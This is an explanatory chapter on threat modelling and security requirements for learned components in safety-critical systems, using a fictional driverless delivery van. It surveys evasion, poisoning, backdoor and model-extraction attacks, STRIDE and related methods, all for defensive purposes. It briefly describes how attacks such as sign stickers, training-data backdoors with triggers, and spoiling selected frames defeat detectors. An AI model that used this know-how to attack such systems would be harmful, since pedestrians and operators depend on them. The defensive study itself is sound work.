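# Security requirements and threat modelling for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

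## What has to be protected, and why learned components are different

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do grave damage, such as a car, an aircraft or a drone. Many now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning instead of from rules written by a programmer, as it once would have. Examples include an object detector that finds people in a camera image and a trained controller that decides how hard to brake. Threat modelling means recording what in such a system needs protection, from whom, what the attacker knows and can do, and how an attack could lead to harm. Engineers use this record, called the threat model, to derive security requirements, which are testable conditions on the component, its data or the system around it.

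The example here is a fictional driverless delivery van, with invented numbers, travelling at 30 km/h. A neural network detects pedestrians up to 30 m away in images from a camera that records 10 frames a second. The van also has a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a conventional emergency brake with no learned components. The van covers about 8.3 m a second, or 0.83 m per frame, so it would reach a pedestrian standing 30 m ahead in 3.6 seconds. The detector therefore has at most 36 frames in which to find her, and fewer in which the van would still have enough distance to brake.

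### Safety and security

A detector's misses come in runs, so 36 frames give less protection than they would if each miss were independent. With independent misses, a detector that missed one frame in ten would miss all 36 about once in 10^36 approaches. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a simulation study of pedestrian detection, with fog set to 50 per cent, that ran five trials with adults and five with children. The detector consistently missed the children but found the adults, sometimes late. Ten trials in a simulator are weak evidence about any real vehicle, but they illustrate the failure that matters here, in which whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame also hides her in the next.

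That detector's failure was a matter of safety, which is freedom from accidental harm, because nobody attacked it. Security is protection from deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also distinguish the two by intent, and borrow an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes it again on arrival, and if noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers disagree. An attacker, Eve, may change exactly the same bits as the noise, but she knows about the check and recomputes the checksum too, so Bob notices nothing. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Mühlberg (2022), in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT*, makes the more general point that safety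 engineering controls recognised hazards that are expected to stay within certain parameters, while an intelligent adversary can act outside the limits the designers considered.

Safety and security also differ in the direction of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for distinguishing the two terms in Chinese engineering, uses a definition from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. An attack on the van can involve both. If someone alters the street scene so that the detector reports no pedestrian, the planning software computes a path for an empty road, and the van hits her without braking. Bakirtzis, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Challenges of Cyber-Physical Systems Security Modeling*, observe that adversaries can now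 trigger accidents intentionally, and complain that engineers still model the security of such machines as if they were office computers.

Safety flaws and safety mechanisms can also create security risks. A gap like the one for children in fog becomes a security vulnerability once an attacker learns of it, because he can wait for fog to exploit it. Safety mechanisms can give attackers a way in, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air update channels as examples. The van's emergency brake is a minor example, since anyone who can make the detector report a person who is not there can stop the van in traffic.

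Safety and security overlap heavily, but the distinction is still useful when engineers collect evidence. Test drives can show how often fog occurs in the van's district, but not how often an attacker will pick the one pattern that works. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes a single definition that covers both, arguing that definitions are man-made and that the useful one is whichever leads to the most effective solutions. For the pedestrian she is plainly right, because the collision is the same whatever caused it.

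### How a learned component comes about

Developers of a pedestrian detector start by collecting images from its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. Annotators then draw a box around every pedestrian in every image. The written rules they follow must specify whether to count cyclists, people half hidden behind parked cars, and reflections in shop windows.

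Next, the developers train the network, which is a function f(x; w), where x is an image and w is a long list of numbers called weights. For each training image xᵢ, a loss function L scores the disagreement between the network's output and the annotation yᵢ. The training algorithm adjusts w in small steps to make the total loss, Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), as small as it can. The developers then test the network on images not used in training, choose settings such as the confidence above which a detection counts, and install the weights on the van's computer. The network then processes every new frame with the same w until the next update. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two phases the training stage and the deployment stage.

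The van's detector is a perception model: it turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A control model turns such a description, or the raw sensor data, into an action like steering or braking. Developers often train control models by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward instead of from annotated examples. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) reports its growing use for driving strategies. The difference between the two kinds of model affects where a defender can stop an error. A wrong detection still has to pass through the planning software before the van moves, and the lidar data can contradict it. A wrong output from a control model is already a command, so only a later safeguard, such as a limit on steering angle or an independent brake, can stop it.

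### Attacks and attackers

According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem consists of an asset of value, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. On a machine that can injure people, an asset is anything whose compromise can lead to harm. For the van, the assets are the training images and their annotations, the model weights, the scene in front of the camera, the frames sent to the computer, and the resulting list of detections.

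Evasion is an attack on x in which the attacker changes what the component senses in operation so that its output is wrong. The change can be too slight for people to notice, but visible changes can also work on the street. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

In a poisoning attack, someone compromises the component before deployment by corrupting the training data, and therefore the resulting weights, or by tampering with the model itself. Google's Gmail spam filter, for example, learned continuously from new mail. Around 2016, attackers sent it millions of emails to corrupt what it learned so that other malicious mail would get through.

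A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only with a trigger. In 2017 BadNets, the first published attack of this kind, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Because ordinary test images contain no trigger, good test scores are no evidence that a model has no backdoor. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the input in operation, so someone attacking the van would have to reach the data set first and bring the trigger to the street later.

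Model extraction targets w. An attacker sends inputs to the model, records the outputs, and uses them to build a copy that behaves much like the original. Physical access allows another method. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them. The theft itself injures nobody, but the attacker can use the copy to develop an evasion attack away from the target system.

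The taxonomy describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and access. It distinguishes three kinds of goal. An attacker who targets integrity wants a wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian. An attacker who targets privacy wants the weights or the training images. An attacker who targets availability wants the service to stop, which does not require a false detection. For example, some attacks feed a network inputs that take unusually long to process, and at 10 frames a second the van's detector has only a tenth of a second for each frame.

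An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where he knows everything about the model, to black-box, where he can at most try inputs and watch the results. A former employee with a copy of the weights and training data is a white-box attacker on the van, and a passer-by with a poster is a black-box one. Someone who knows which public network the developers started from, but not the weights they ended with, is a grey-box attacker. Secrecy gives less protection than one would hope, because an attack developed on a substitute model often works on the real one, and developers share a great deal. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) mentions a study of Android apps built on TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running models on phones. More than 87 per cent were structurally similar to one another, and an attack succeeded on all ten apps that the researchers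 chose as representative.

Access means what the attacker can control or query. An annotator at a subcontractor controls the labels on the training images and sometimes chooses the images too. The supplier of a ready-made network controls the model. The maintainer of an open-source training library controls its source code. Someone who buys the computer from a scrapped van can query the detector as often as they like. The person with the poster controls only the scene, but that is enough for evasion.

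The NIST document deliberately leaves out conventional break-ins to the platform on which a model runs. A threat model for the van has to include them, because an intruder can poison the detector by ordinary hacking, entering through the update channel and swapping the weights file. Of the 52 papers on threats that Chen and Babar collected, only 7 concern attacks on the surrounding system, while 30 concern attacks on models and 15 concern attacks on data.

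### Why ordinary software security does not suffice

Passwords, signed updates and code review protect the van's computer as they protect any other. But they depend on being able to tell correct behaviour from incorrect, and nobody has written down what correct behaviour is for a pedestrian detector. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly from examples, and the rules alone are never enough. Yet ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have a complete specification against which to check each step of the design. The training set cannot replace that specification, because it is a finite list of cases, while a specification also covers cases that nobody has listed,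 possibly infinitely many.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the verification and testing in the standard's software part still applies to learned components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half remains applicable (0.50 of verification and 0.52 of testing). If there is a specification but engineers cannot interpret the model's inner workings, 0.97 of testing remains applicable but only 0.26 of verification. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. These are two researchers' judgements from 2018, and the standards have changed since. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) addresses learned components directly, but its stated scope covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention deliberate attack.

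Partial specifications exist. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so software can discard any taller detection. This rule removes some false detections, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, whom the van could then hit.

The scene itself is an input, and anyone can alter it. Ordinary security checks, at every interface, who is sending and whether the message is well formed. Alice's authentication code can do this for the cable between camera and computer, proving that a frame came from the van's own camera and that nobody changed it on the way. It cannot authenticate what the camera sees in the street, so a person with paint or a printed sheet can change the detector's input without touching the van. Filtering out suspicious images is also hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting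 manipulated inputs is as difficult as building a model that withstands them. They add that the common learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes give, so most defences are trusted because they seem to work. The attacker does face one obstacle that he would not meet inside a computer, because his pattern has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. On the van, it has to do so over many frames as the distance shrinks.

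Training data also need protection, because they determine behaviour as code does. If the annotation rules exclude anyone more than half hidden behind a parked car, the detector will learn to treat such people as background, though no line of source code mentions them. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for automated driving, warns that ambiguities and gaps in annotation instructions can severely impair the perception system, and finds that the instructions remain poorly defined. A malicious annotator could produce the same result on purpose, and a code review would not reveal it. Developers can version and sign the data, as they do software, but a signature shows only that the data have not changed since someone signed them. Finding the damage afterwards is difficult because, again, there is no specification to check against. According to one result in the NIST survey,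 a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

### The order of the work

The van's developers first find out what each stakeholder needs, including the operator, the pedestrians on its route and the authority that will license it. They list the threats to the detector and its data, and compare the list with what published attacks have achieved. They then rate the risks. The car industry uses one analysis for accidents (HARA) and another for attacks (TARA). The developers write numerical requirements for the risks they cannot accept, and arrange the lidar and the emergency brake so that fooling the detector does not by itself cause a collision. They test the result against the requirements and submit the evidence to the authority for approval in an assurance case, a structured argument that the van is acceptably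 safe and secure for its stated use. When they retrain the detector, or when someone publishes a new attack, they return to the threat model and redo whatever the change affects.

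## Finding out what stakeholders need

The van's developers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They include the camera, the lidar, the detector, the planning software, the emergency brake and the update channel. They also include the subcontractor's annotation work, because its mistakes end up in the weights. The street and the people in it stay outside. Nobody will write requirements for anything beyond the boundary, so the developers should be able to justify each exclusion. *Information Security Analysis in the Passenger-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (Bakhtina and Matulevičius, 2021) analyses a driverless ride-hailing service whose passengers can change the destination or the speed on a tablet in the car. It covers only the exchange between passenger and car, and excludes attacks on the in-vehicle network and the provider's central system. That scope suits a study of passengers,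 but the same boundary around the van would leave it with no requirement against a swapped weights file.

The developers then write down the operational design domain (ODD), which for the van is town streets with a 30 km/h limit, by day or under street lighting, without thick fog. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), and 63 per cent of the practitioners brought up ODDs. Several mentioned that a vehicle also has to detect when it has left its ODD. An ODD limits the roads and weather a vehicle drives in, but not what an attacker does there. An attacker can even force the van out of its ODD by smearing the lens, and the developers have to decide what the van should do then.

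### Stakeholders and their losses

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 163 papers and describes five roles in machine-learning projects: business experts, requirements engineers, software engineers, domain experts and data scientists. These roles include no security specialists and nobody outside the project. The van's stakeholder list needs to be longer and to include the losses each stakeholder wants to prevent.

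The operator worries about robberies and late parcels, and a forced stop can cause both. The safety engineer wants the van to avoid every collision it can. The data scientist needs images and annotations she can trust, since she cannot inspect them all. The supplier of the pretrained network wants to keep its weights secret, and the regulator does not want to license a van that strangers can make dangerous. People on the pavement do not want to be hit and would prefer not to be filmed. Investigators want evidence after a collision. A delivery van has no passengers, but passengers in the ride-hailing study had payment details and login credentials at stake as well as their safety.

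Few stakeholders will volunteer a security need. Van Deursen and Cannegieter, in an article for a requirements-engineering magazine, suggest asking them whether they want a disgruntled employee to change their data. The answer, "Of course not!", is so obvious that nobody asks the question or writes the answer down, and the developers end up choosing the security features themselves. The interviewer therefore has to describe possible losses and let stakeholders react to them.

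The interviews will produce more losses than the developers can pursue at once. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes one way of choosing, although it dealt with uses for assurance cases rather than losses. The researchers asked ten security experts at a car manufacturer to rank the five most valuable scenarios from a workshop list. They then interviewed a key stakeholder for each of the top five, such as the person responsible for legal risk. The van's developers could copy this procedure, but they would need a different criterion because the experts ranked the scenarios by value to the company. Pedestrians have no say in such a ranking, so someone has to represent them, perhaps a residents' group or an association for blind people.

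### What practitioners know about attacks

Developers who only ask colleagues what worries them will hear little about attacks on learned components. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners for their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. The answers included 21 mentions of security problems specific to machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data in some general sense. About 17 per cent of the participants said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of those five described image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

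Five reports from volunteers cannot give an attack rate for any industry, but one of them is useful to the van's developers. It describes employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. An interviewer who asks only about attacks by outsiders would miss this threat.

In fourteen answers, participants called poisoning irrelevant because no outsider could reach the training data, and in eleven they called evasion irrelevant because no attacker could reach the inputs. The second reason does not hold for the van, which takes its input from a public street. People who knew about attacks on machine learning rated the threats as more relevant, but only 28.7 per cent said they did. The threats that developers hear about will therefore depend on whom they invite.

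*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, which asked about access rather than worry. Of its 271 practitioners, 9.2 per cent, or about 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6 per cent of cases. This offers limited reassurance, because fewer than half of the participants with closed data used no public data, and a tenth took more than three quarters of theirs from public sources. Nearly half of all participants (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned models from third parties, which is a good reason to include those suppliers when discussing requirements.

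The researchers conclude that academic work often overestimates what attackers can do. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but few participants drew that share of their data from public sources. Only 4.1 per cent of participants gave outsiders the access that white-box evasion requires, while 34.6 per cent gave enough for black-box evasion. The van fits neither group well, because anyone can put something in front of its camera but they see only how the van moves, not its list of detections. Outsiders could submit inputs without seeing any outputs in 7.4 per cent of the surveyed cases, and Grosse and colleagues want more research on attacks that work under that restriction. It is therefore more useful for the van's developers to ask a colleague who could change a training image than to ask whether the colleague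 is worried about poisoning.

### Choosing a method

The usual argument for eliciting requirements early is cost. According to CERT's *Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE)*, a defect in the requirements costs 10 to 200 times more to correct during implementation than while the team is still writing them. A range this wide supports starting early but does not help in choosing a method. An interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice* said that correcting annotation errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as proper labelling would have.

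| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse cases | Ordinary uses of the system, and people who might want to spoil them | Short attack stories, each attached to the use it threatens |
| SQUARE | Agreed definitions, documents about the system, a risk assessment | A categorised and prioritised list of security requirements |
| Goal models | The objectives of each party | A diagram of goals and sub-goals that shows where they conflict |
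| STPA-Sec | Losses that stakeholders will not accept | Dangerous system states, and constraints that prevent them |

Misuse cases take the least effort. A use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, by Sindre and Opdahl, extends the idea to misuse because use cases handle functions well but security poorly. RIT's lecture slides, *Misuse Cases*, give the example of a car thief whose goal of stealing the car threatens the driver's goal of driving it, and compare the analysis to chess. For the van, the misuse case "hide the pedestrian from the camera" threatens the use case "brake for a pedestrian". If the developers add a lidar check, the attacker may try to hide the pedestrian from both sensors. An afternoon of this is worthwhile on almost any project because residents and drivers can join in without training,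 but it finds only the attacks the participants think of.

SQUARE takes much more effort. *Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) Methodology* (Mead, Hough and Stehney, 2005) sets out a nine-step process that includes agreeing on definitions, assessing risks, and eliciting and validating requirements. According to the paper, teams have also used the process to evaluate existing systems. The effort is worthwhile when several companies have to work from the same list of requirements, as the van's manufacturer, network supplier and annotation contractor do. Agreeing on definitions may be the most valuable part, given how differently people understand "pedestrian". The process is older than the current use of neural networks in vehicles, so the team has to remember to examine the training data too.

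Goal models are useful when stakeholders disagree. Pei and colleagues name KAOS for functional goals, the NFR framework for qualities such as security, and iStar for relations between the people and organisations involved. Modellers split each goal into sub-goals until a component or a person can fulfil each one. This takes time and a trained modeller, so the van's developers would do best to keep it for goals that conflict.

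STPA-Sec is the security version of a hazard analysis that Leveson developed. Analysts first identify the losses, then examine the system's control structure to find how an attacker might cause them. This is worth the effort when people can die even though every part works as designed, as when the planning software acts on a false report of an empty road. For the van, a list of losses followed by a misuse-case workshop would be a sensible minimum.

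### From safety requirements to security requirements

Once developers know what stakeholders want, they have to turn it into requirements for a neural network. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for longer than security engineers. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the literature and finds significant gaps. It discusses two safety assurance frameworks, SACE for the whole autonomous system and AMLAS for the learned component. Hawkins is the lead author of both, but neither gives detailed guidance on how to structure a clear requirement for a learned component, how to assess it, or how to trace it back to the system.

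The finding that nobody can fully specify "pedestrian", familiar from Salay and Czarnecki, also matters for security because it affects the people who label the data. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own first labels only 81 per cent of the time. Street images may be easier or harder to label than web pages. But if honest annotators are anywhere near that inconsistent, a saboteur who falsifies one label in a hundred will not stand out. *RE for AI in Practice*, an interview study with 20 participants, reports that practitioners were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Settling such cases in writing improves the detector and makes deliberate mislabelling easier to spot.

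Shahbeigi and Hawkins find no universally accepted formal definition of robustness, but they report a proposal that the learned component should detect an object whenever a human driver still could after the image is changed. This works well for road signs with stickers on them, which people can still read easily. It gives no guidance for the lidar, because drivers can't see laser pulses.

The survey's advice on context needs changing before security engineers use it. Missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one, so safety engineers can give the empty road less weight, but an attacker will choose the busy one. The four criteria for training data that the survey takes from AMLAS (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) are also too few, since a data set could score well on all of them and still contain some planted images. Security engineers also need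 to ask where each image came from and who has handled it since.

Traceability is harder for security than for safety. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why a set of lower-level requirements is enough to achieve the higher-level one. An interviewee of Habibullah and colleagues in effect gave one when they recommended using several algorithms and sensors in parallel because they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This reasoning is good when failures are independent accidents, but against an attacker it holds only if deceiving the camera does not help the attacker deceive the lidar, and the satisfaction argument has to include the reason why it does not.

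Practitioners struggle with this step even when they don't have to consider attackers. Ninety per cent of those interviewees discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the annotations had to be, and warned that things easily get lost in the many translations between teams. Another described clients whose requirements are well written but impossible to meet with the clients' own data. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same seven group interviews with 19 practitioners, so the two papers count as one sample. It adds a workshop in Gothenburg, where 25 people from industry voted on the most important topics in specifying data. Data selection and data variation ranked highest, and protection against tampering was not among the 19 topics.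 This suggests that security will be left out unless someone deliberately raises it, although the study was not about security.

### Two conflicts

The operator wants few false stops, and people on the street want the van to brake early. Suppose the detector falsely reports a person in one frame out of a thousand. The van processes 36,000 frames an hour, so stopping at every detection could cause 36 false stops an hour. The operator proposes waiting for five detections in a row before stopping, which would remove nearly all isolated errors.

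Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked car 9 m ahead of the van. If the brakes slow the van by 5 m/s every second, it needs v²/2a = 8.33²/10, or about 6.9 m, to stop. If we ignore delays in the computer and the brakes, a van that reacts to the first detection stops about 2 m short of her. A van that waits for four more frames travels another 3.3 m before braking and hits her at about 13 km/h. The rule also helps an attacker, who only has to spoil every fifth frame to keep the van from ever braking.

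The developers resolve this by ranking injury above delay, so the operator may reduce false stops only by means that do not lengthen the stopping distance. The van could brake fully at the first detection and release the brakes if neither the next four frames nor the lidar confirms it. The woman then keeps her full 9 m, and an isolated error slows the van by about 7 km/h instead of stopping it. Spoiling every fifth frame no longer prevents braking, because the van is already braking during the other four. The operator still has to pay for a better detector, since 36 jolts an hour can damage the parcels and endanger a cyclist behind. The rule also does not stop someone from using a convincing poster, which produces a detection in every frame.

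The other conflict is over recordings. Without images, investigators can hardly tell an attack from a malfunction, as the two reports about autonomous vehicles in the 2022 survey showed. But the camera takes 288,000 frames in an eight-hour day, and most of them show people who have nothing to do with any incident. The law may not settle this conflict quickly. *RE for AI in Practice* reports that unclear requirements under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, are one source of ambiguity for annotation teams.

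As a compromise, the van can keep only the last 30 seconds of images in memory, overwriting them continuously, and save them when it brakes hard, hits something, or gets conflicting readings from its camera and lidar. It can keep the list of detections, which contains no faces, for longer. Investigators won't have images of an attacker who practises without triggering a save. Passers-by lose some privacy near every hard stop, and at 36 false alarms an hour the van would save up to 18 minutes of images every hour, so false alarms are a problem for them as well as for the operator. The developers should also keep saved images out of the training data unless someone has checked them, because a person who can make the van brake could otherwise choose what the next detector is trained on.

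### The van's security goals

A security goal states what an attacker must not be able to bring about, at the level of the whole system. It does not mention the neural network, so it stays valid when the developers replace the network. It contains no numerical thresholds either, which belong in the requirements. Theft of the weights gets no goal of its own. The supplier can protect its commercial interest by contract, and the danger to pedestrians comes from the evasion attack that a thief could develop, which the goal on collisions covers. The developers and stakeholders agree on these three:

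1. An attacker must not be able to make the van hit a person whom it would otherwise have avoided.
2. An attacker must not be able to make the van stop, or keep it standing, by deceiving it about what is in its path. A person who really stands in the road will stop the van, and should.
3. An attacker must not be able to read the van's recordings of passers-by, or alter or delete them before investigators have used them.

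## Listing the threats to the component and its data

Once the security goals are agreed, the van's developers look for ways an attacker could defeat them. They record each one as a threat scenario, a statement of how an attacker compromises an asset and what happens as a result. A team that works from memory will mostly list attacks it has read about, so in the usual methods the team first draws the system and then examines the drawing part by part.

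### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows how data move through a system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of element in the diagram's basic form. An external entity is a person or thing outside the system that supplies or receives data. A process changes data, a data store holds them, and a data flow carries them from one element to another.

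A diagram of conventional braking software could begin at the sensors, but the van's has to begin with the first training image, because someone who changes the training images can change how the van brakes a year later. The table groups the diagram's elements by who controls them.

| Zone | Elements | What comes in from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Street | The physical scene (external entity) | Whatever anyone puts there |
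| Collection | Image selection (process), image archive (data store) | Images from test vans and public data sets, frames that vans in service have saved |
| Annotation contractor | Labelling (process) | Images, annotation rules |
| Training | Labelled data (data store), training and testing (processes) | Labelled images, the supplier's pretrained network, open-source training code |
| Release | Model store (data store), deployment (process) | Weights, test results |
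| Van | Camera, lidar, detector, planner and brakes (processes), recordings (data store) | Light and laser reflections from the street, new weights through the update channel |

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram that marks where data pass into someone else's control. The van's diagram has one around each zone. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, place boundaries according to what an attacker could reach. Their example is a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They draw a boundary between data preparation and model training because different teams may do the two jobs and attackers have good reason to alter labelled data. They draw none between training and tuning, and their method lists no threats for data flows that stay inside one boundary. This saves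 time but leaves out threats from engineers who work inside the boundary. The van's developers know that annotators elsewhere have sabotaged labels, so they list insider threats in every zone.

The boundary between the street and the camera lens is unusual because nothing can authenticate what the camera sees. The developers therefore mark the whole scene as an untrusted input, although nearly everything in it is harmless. The lidar's reflections cross the same boundary, so one person in the street may be able to affect both sensors, which matters to anyone who later relies on the lidar to catch the detector's mistakes.

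The developers also have to decide how to draw the model. Jaal and Bahsi criticise an earlier threat model of a mobile health system that showed the AI model as an external entity. Analysts normally check external entities for only two of the six kinds of threat described below, and tampering is not one of them, so they could miss the possibility that someone alters the model. Jaal and Bahsi draw the store of finished models as a data store. The van's diagram does the same and shows the running detector separately as a process, because an attacker can replace the weights file without touching the program that loads it.

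One of the four experts who reviewed the healthcare diagram suggested separating the deployed model from the archive of older ones. For the van, this separation reveals another threat, because the archive contains old weights with valid signatures. An attacker who cannot forge a signature might still be able to install last year's detector, whose weaknesses may be public by now.

### The six STRIDE categories

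STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts check each element of the diagram against the categories that apply to it. In the scheme that Jaal and Bahsi use, all six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to both data stores and data flows, and repudiation also applies to data stores. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. The diagram therefore needs the arrow from the scene to the camera, because without it the checklist would not prompt analysts to consider tampering with what the camera sees.

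Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. A device on the van's internal network could pose as the camera and send old frames of an empty street, or a fake server could offer the van an update. Tampering means changing something without permission. The van's diagram shows several things an attacker could tamper with: the archived images, the labels, the weights, the frames on the camera cable, and the list of detections on its way to the planner.

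Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If all the contractor's annotators share one account, the developers may discover that a thousand bounding boxes are missing but be unable to tell who deleted them. Information disclosure occurs when someone without permission views the recordings of passers-by or copies the model's weights.

Denial of service means making something unavailable. Mud on the lens blocks the camera, and an image that takes half a second to process would make the van miss five frames. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have. A configuration mistake might let a contractor's account that should only upload labels also write to the model store.

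An evasion attack from the street does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Jaal and Bahsi treat evasion as tampering with the data flow that carries a patient's data to the model. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian detector and lists manipulated images under both spoofing and tampering. The choice of category matters less than where the attack happens. The developers need separate entries for the camera cable and the scene, because authentication can protect a patient's data on the network but cannot protect the van from a printed sheet in the street.

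### Adapting STRIDE to machine learning

Microsoft designed STRIDE for ordinary software, and several researchers have adapted it. Wilhjelm and Younis (2020), in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, made few changes. They drew a data-flow diagram of an example system and used STRIDE to list attacks on its machine learning. They then ranked the threats with Microsoft's bug bar, a table of severity levels, and took countermeasures from Microsoft's library of attacks. Their method suits a team that already uses STRIDE. But according to Jaal and Bahsi, the diagram leaves out much of the model's life cycle because the model comes from a third party. They add that the resulting list contains only attacks on machine learning. A van team that copied the method would find evasion attacks but might miss a stolen password for the model store.

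STRIDE-AI, a method from 2021, begins with the assets. Its users first carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on each information asset in the development process, then match the failures to the STRIDE categories (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024, *ADMIn*). FMEA is a technique from safety engineering in which engineers write down what a part is for, how it could fail and what the failure would cause.

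The van's labels show how this works. They tell the training algorithm where the pedestrians are. They can fail by omitting a person half hidden behind a car, which trains the detector to overlook such people. After identifying this failure, the analysts look for someone who could cause it on purpose. An attacker could remove the person from the image or remove the box from the labels. If the camera signs each image as it takes it, the signature exposes any change to the image. The labels need separate protection because an annotator draws the box after the image is signed.

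Jaal and Bahsi object that FMEA is complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering, and that the method's threats have no clear connection to its data-flow diagram. The complexity is less of a problem for a vehicle manufacturer, whose safety engineers already use such techniques. FMEA also covers honest mistakes, which cause missing boxes more often than sabotage does. The unclear connection to the diagram is a better reason for caution, because analysts who start from a list of assets can easily forget the flows between them.

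*STRIDE-AI* (2026) is a different framework with the same name, intended for generative AI. In it, elevation of privilege means jailbreaking, in which a user's input makes a model ignore its restrictions. The van's detector takes no instructions from users, so that part of the framework does not apply to it.

In their own adaptation, Jaal and Bahsi keep ordinary STRIDE and concentrate on the diagram, which covers data preparation, training, tuning and the monitoring of the model in use. They found 18 threats to the parts of the healthcare system that involve machine learning. Eight were attacks on the learning itself, such as poisoning. The other ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping or replacing the model file, and a list of machine-learning attacks alone would have missed them.

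An attacker can combine the two kinds of threat, for example by eavesdropping on the model's inputs and outputs, training a copy on them, and using the copy to develop an evasion attack. If one team lists break-ins and another lists attacks on models, both may miss this sequence. Jaal and Bahsi's adaptation is the most useful of those described here for the van's developers, provided they extend the diagram to include the street and the brakes. They also need to add the supplier, since Jaal and Bahsi assume that the organisation develops its model entirely in-house.

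### What an attack catalogue adds

Using STRIDE, the developers write down threats such as "tampering with the training data", but not how an attacker would carry them out. They can look up methods in MITRE ATLAS, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, so a security team that knows one can read the other.

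Kumar and colleagues offer a smaller catalogue. Their method, ADMIn, sorts published attacks into attacks on data, attacks on the model and attacks on inputs, and maps them to a diagram of the development process. They argue that starting from assets may not suit organisations that buy AI software instead of developing it. The van's manufacturer does both, since it buys a network and then trains the detector from it.

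A catalogue is most useful after the developers have made their own list. They can then use it to make each entry more specific and to find attacks they missed. If they start with the catalogue, they will tend to copy attacks that cannot reach the van, such as repeated queries to an online service that the van does not have. No catalogue will contain weaknesses in the van's own braking rules, because those rules exist nowhere else.

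### Starting from the brakes

STPA-Sec, the security version of Leveson's hazard analysis, approaches the system from the opposite end. Its users start with a loss, such as an injured pedestrian, and the command that is supposed to prevent it. On the van, the planner gives the command, the brakes carry it out, and the detector and lidar provide the information on which the planner acts. The analysts then consider four ways in which the command can be unsafe:

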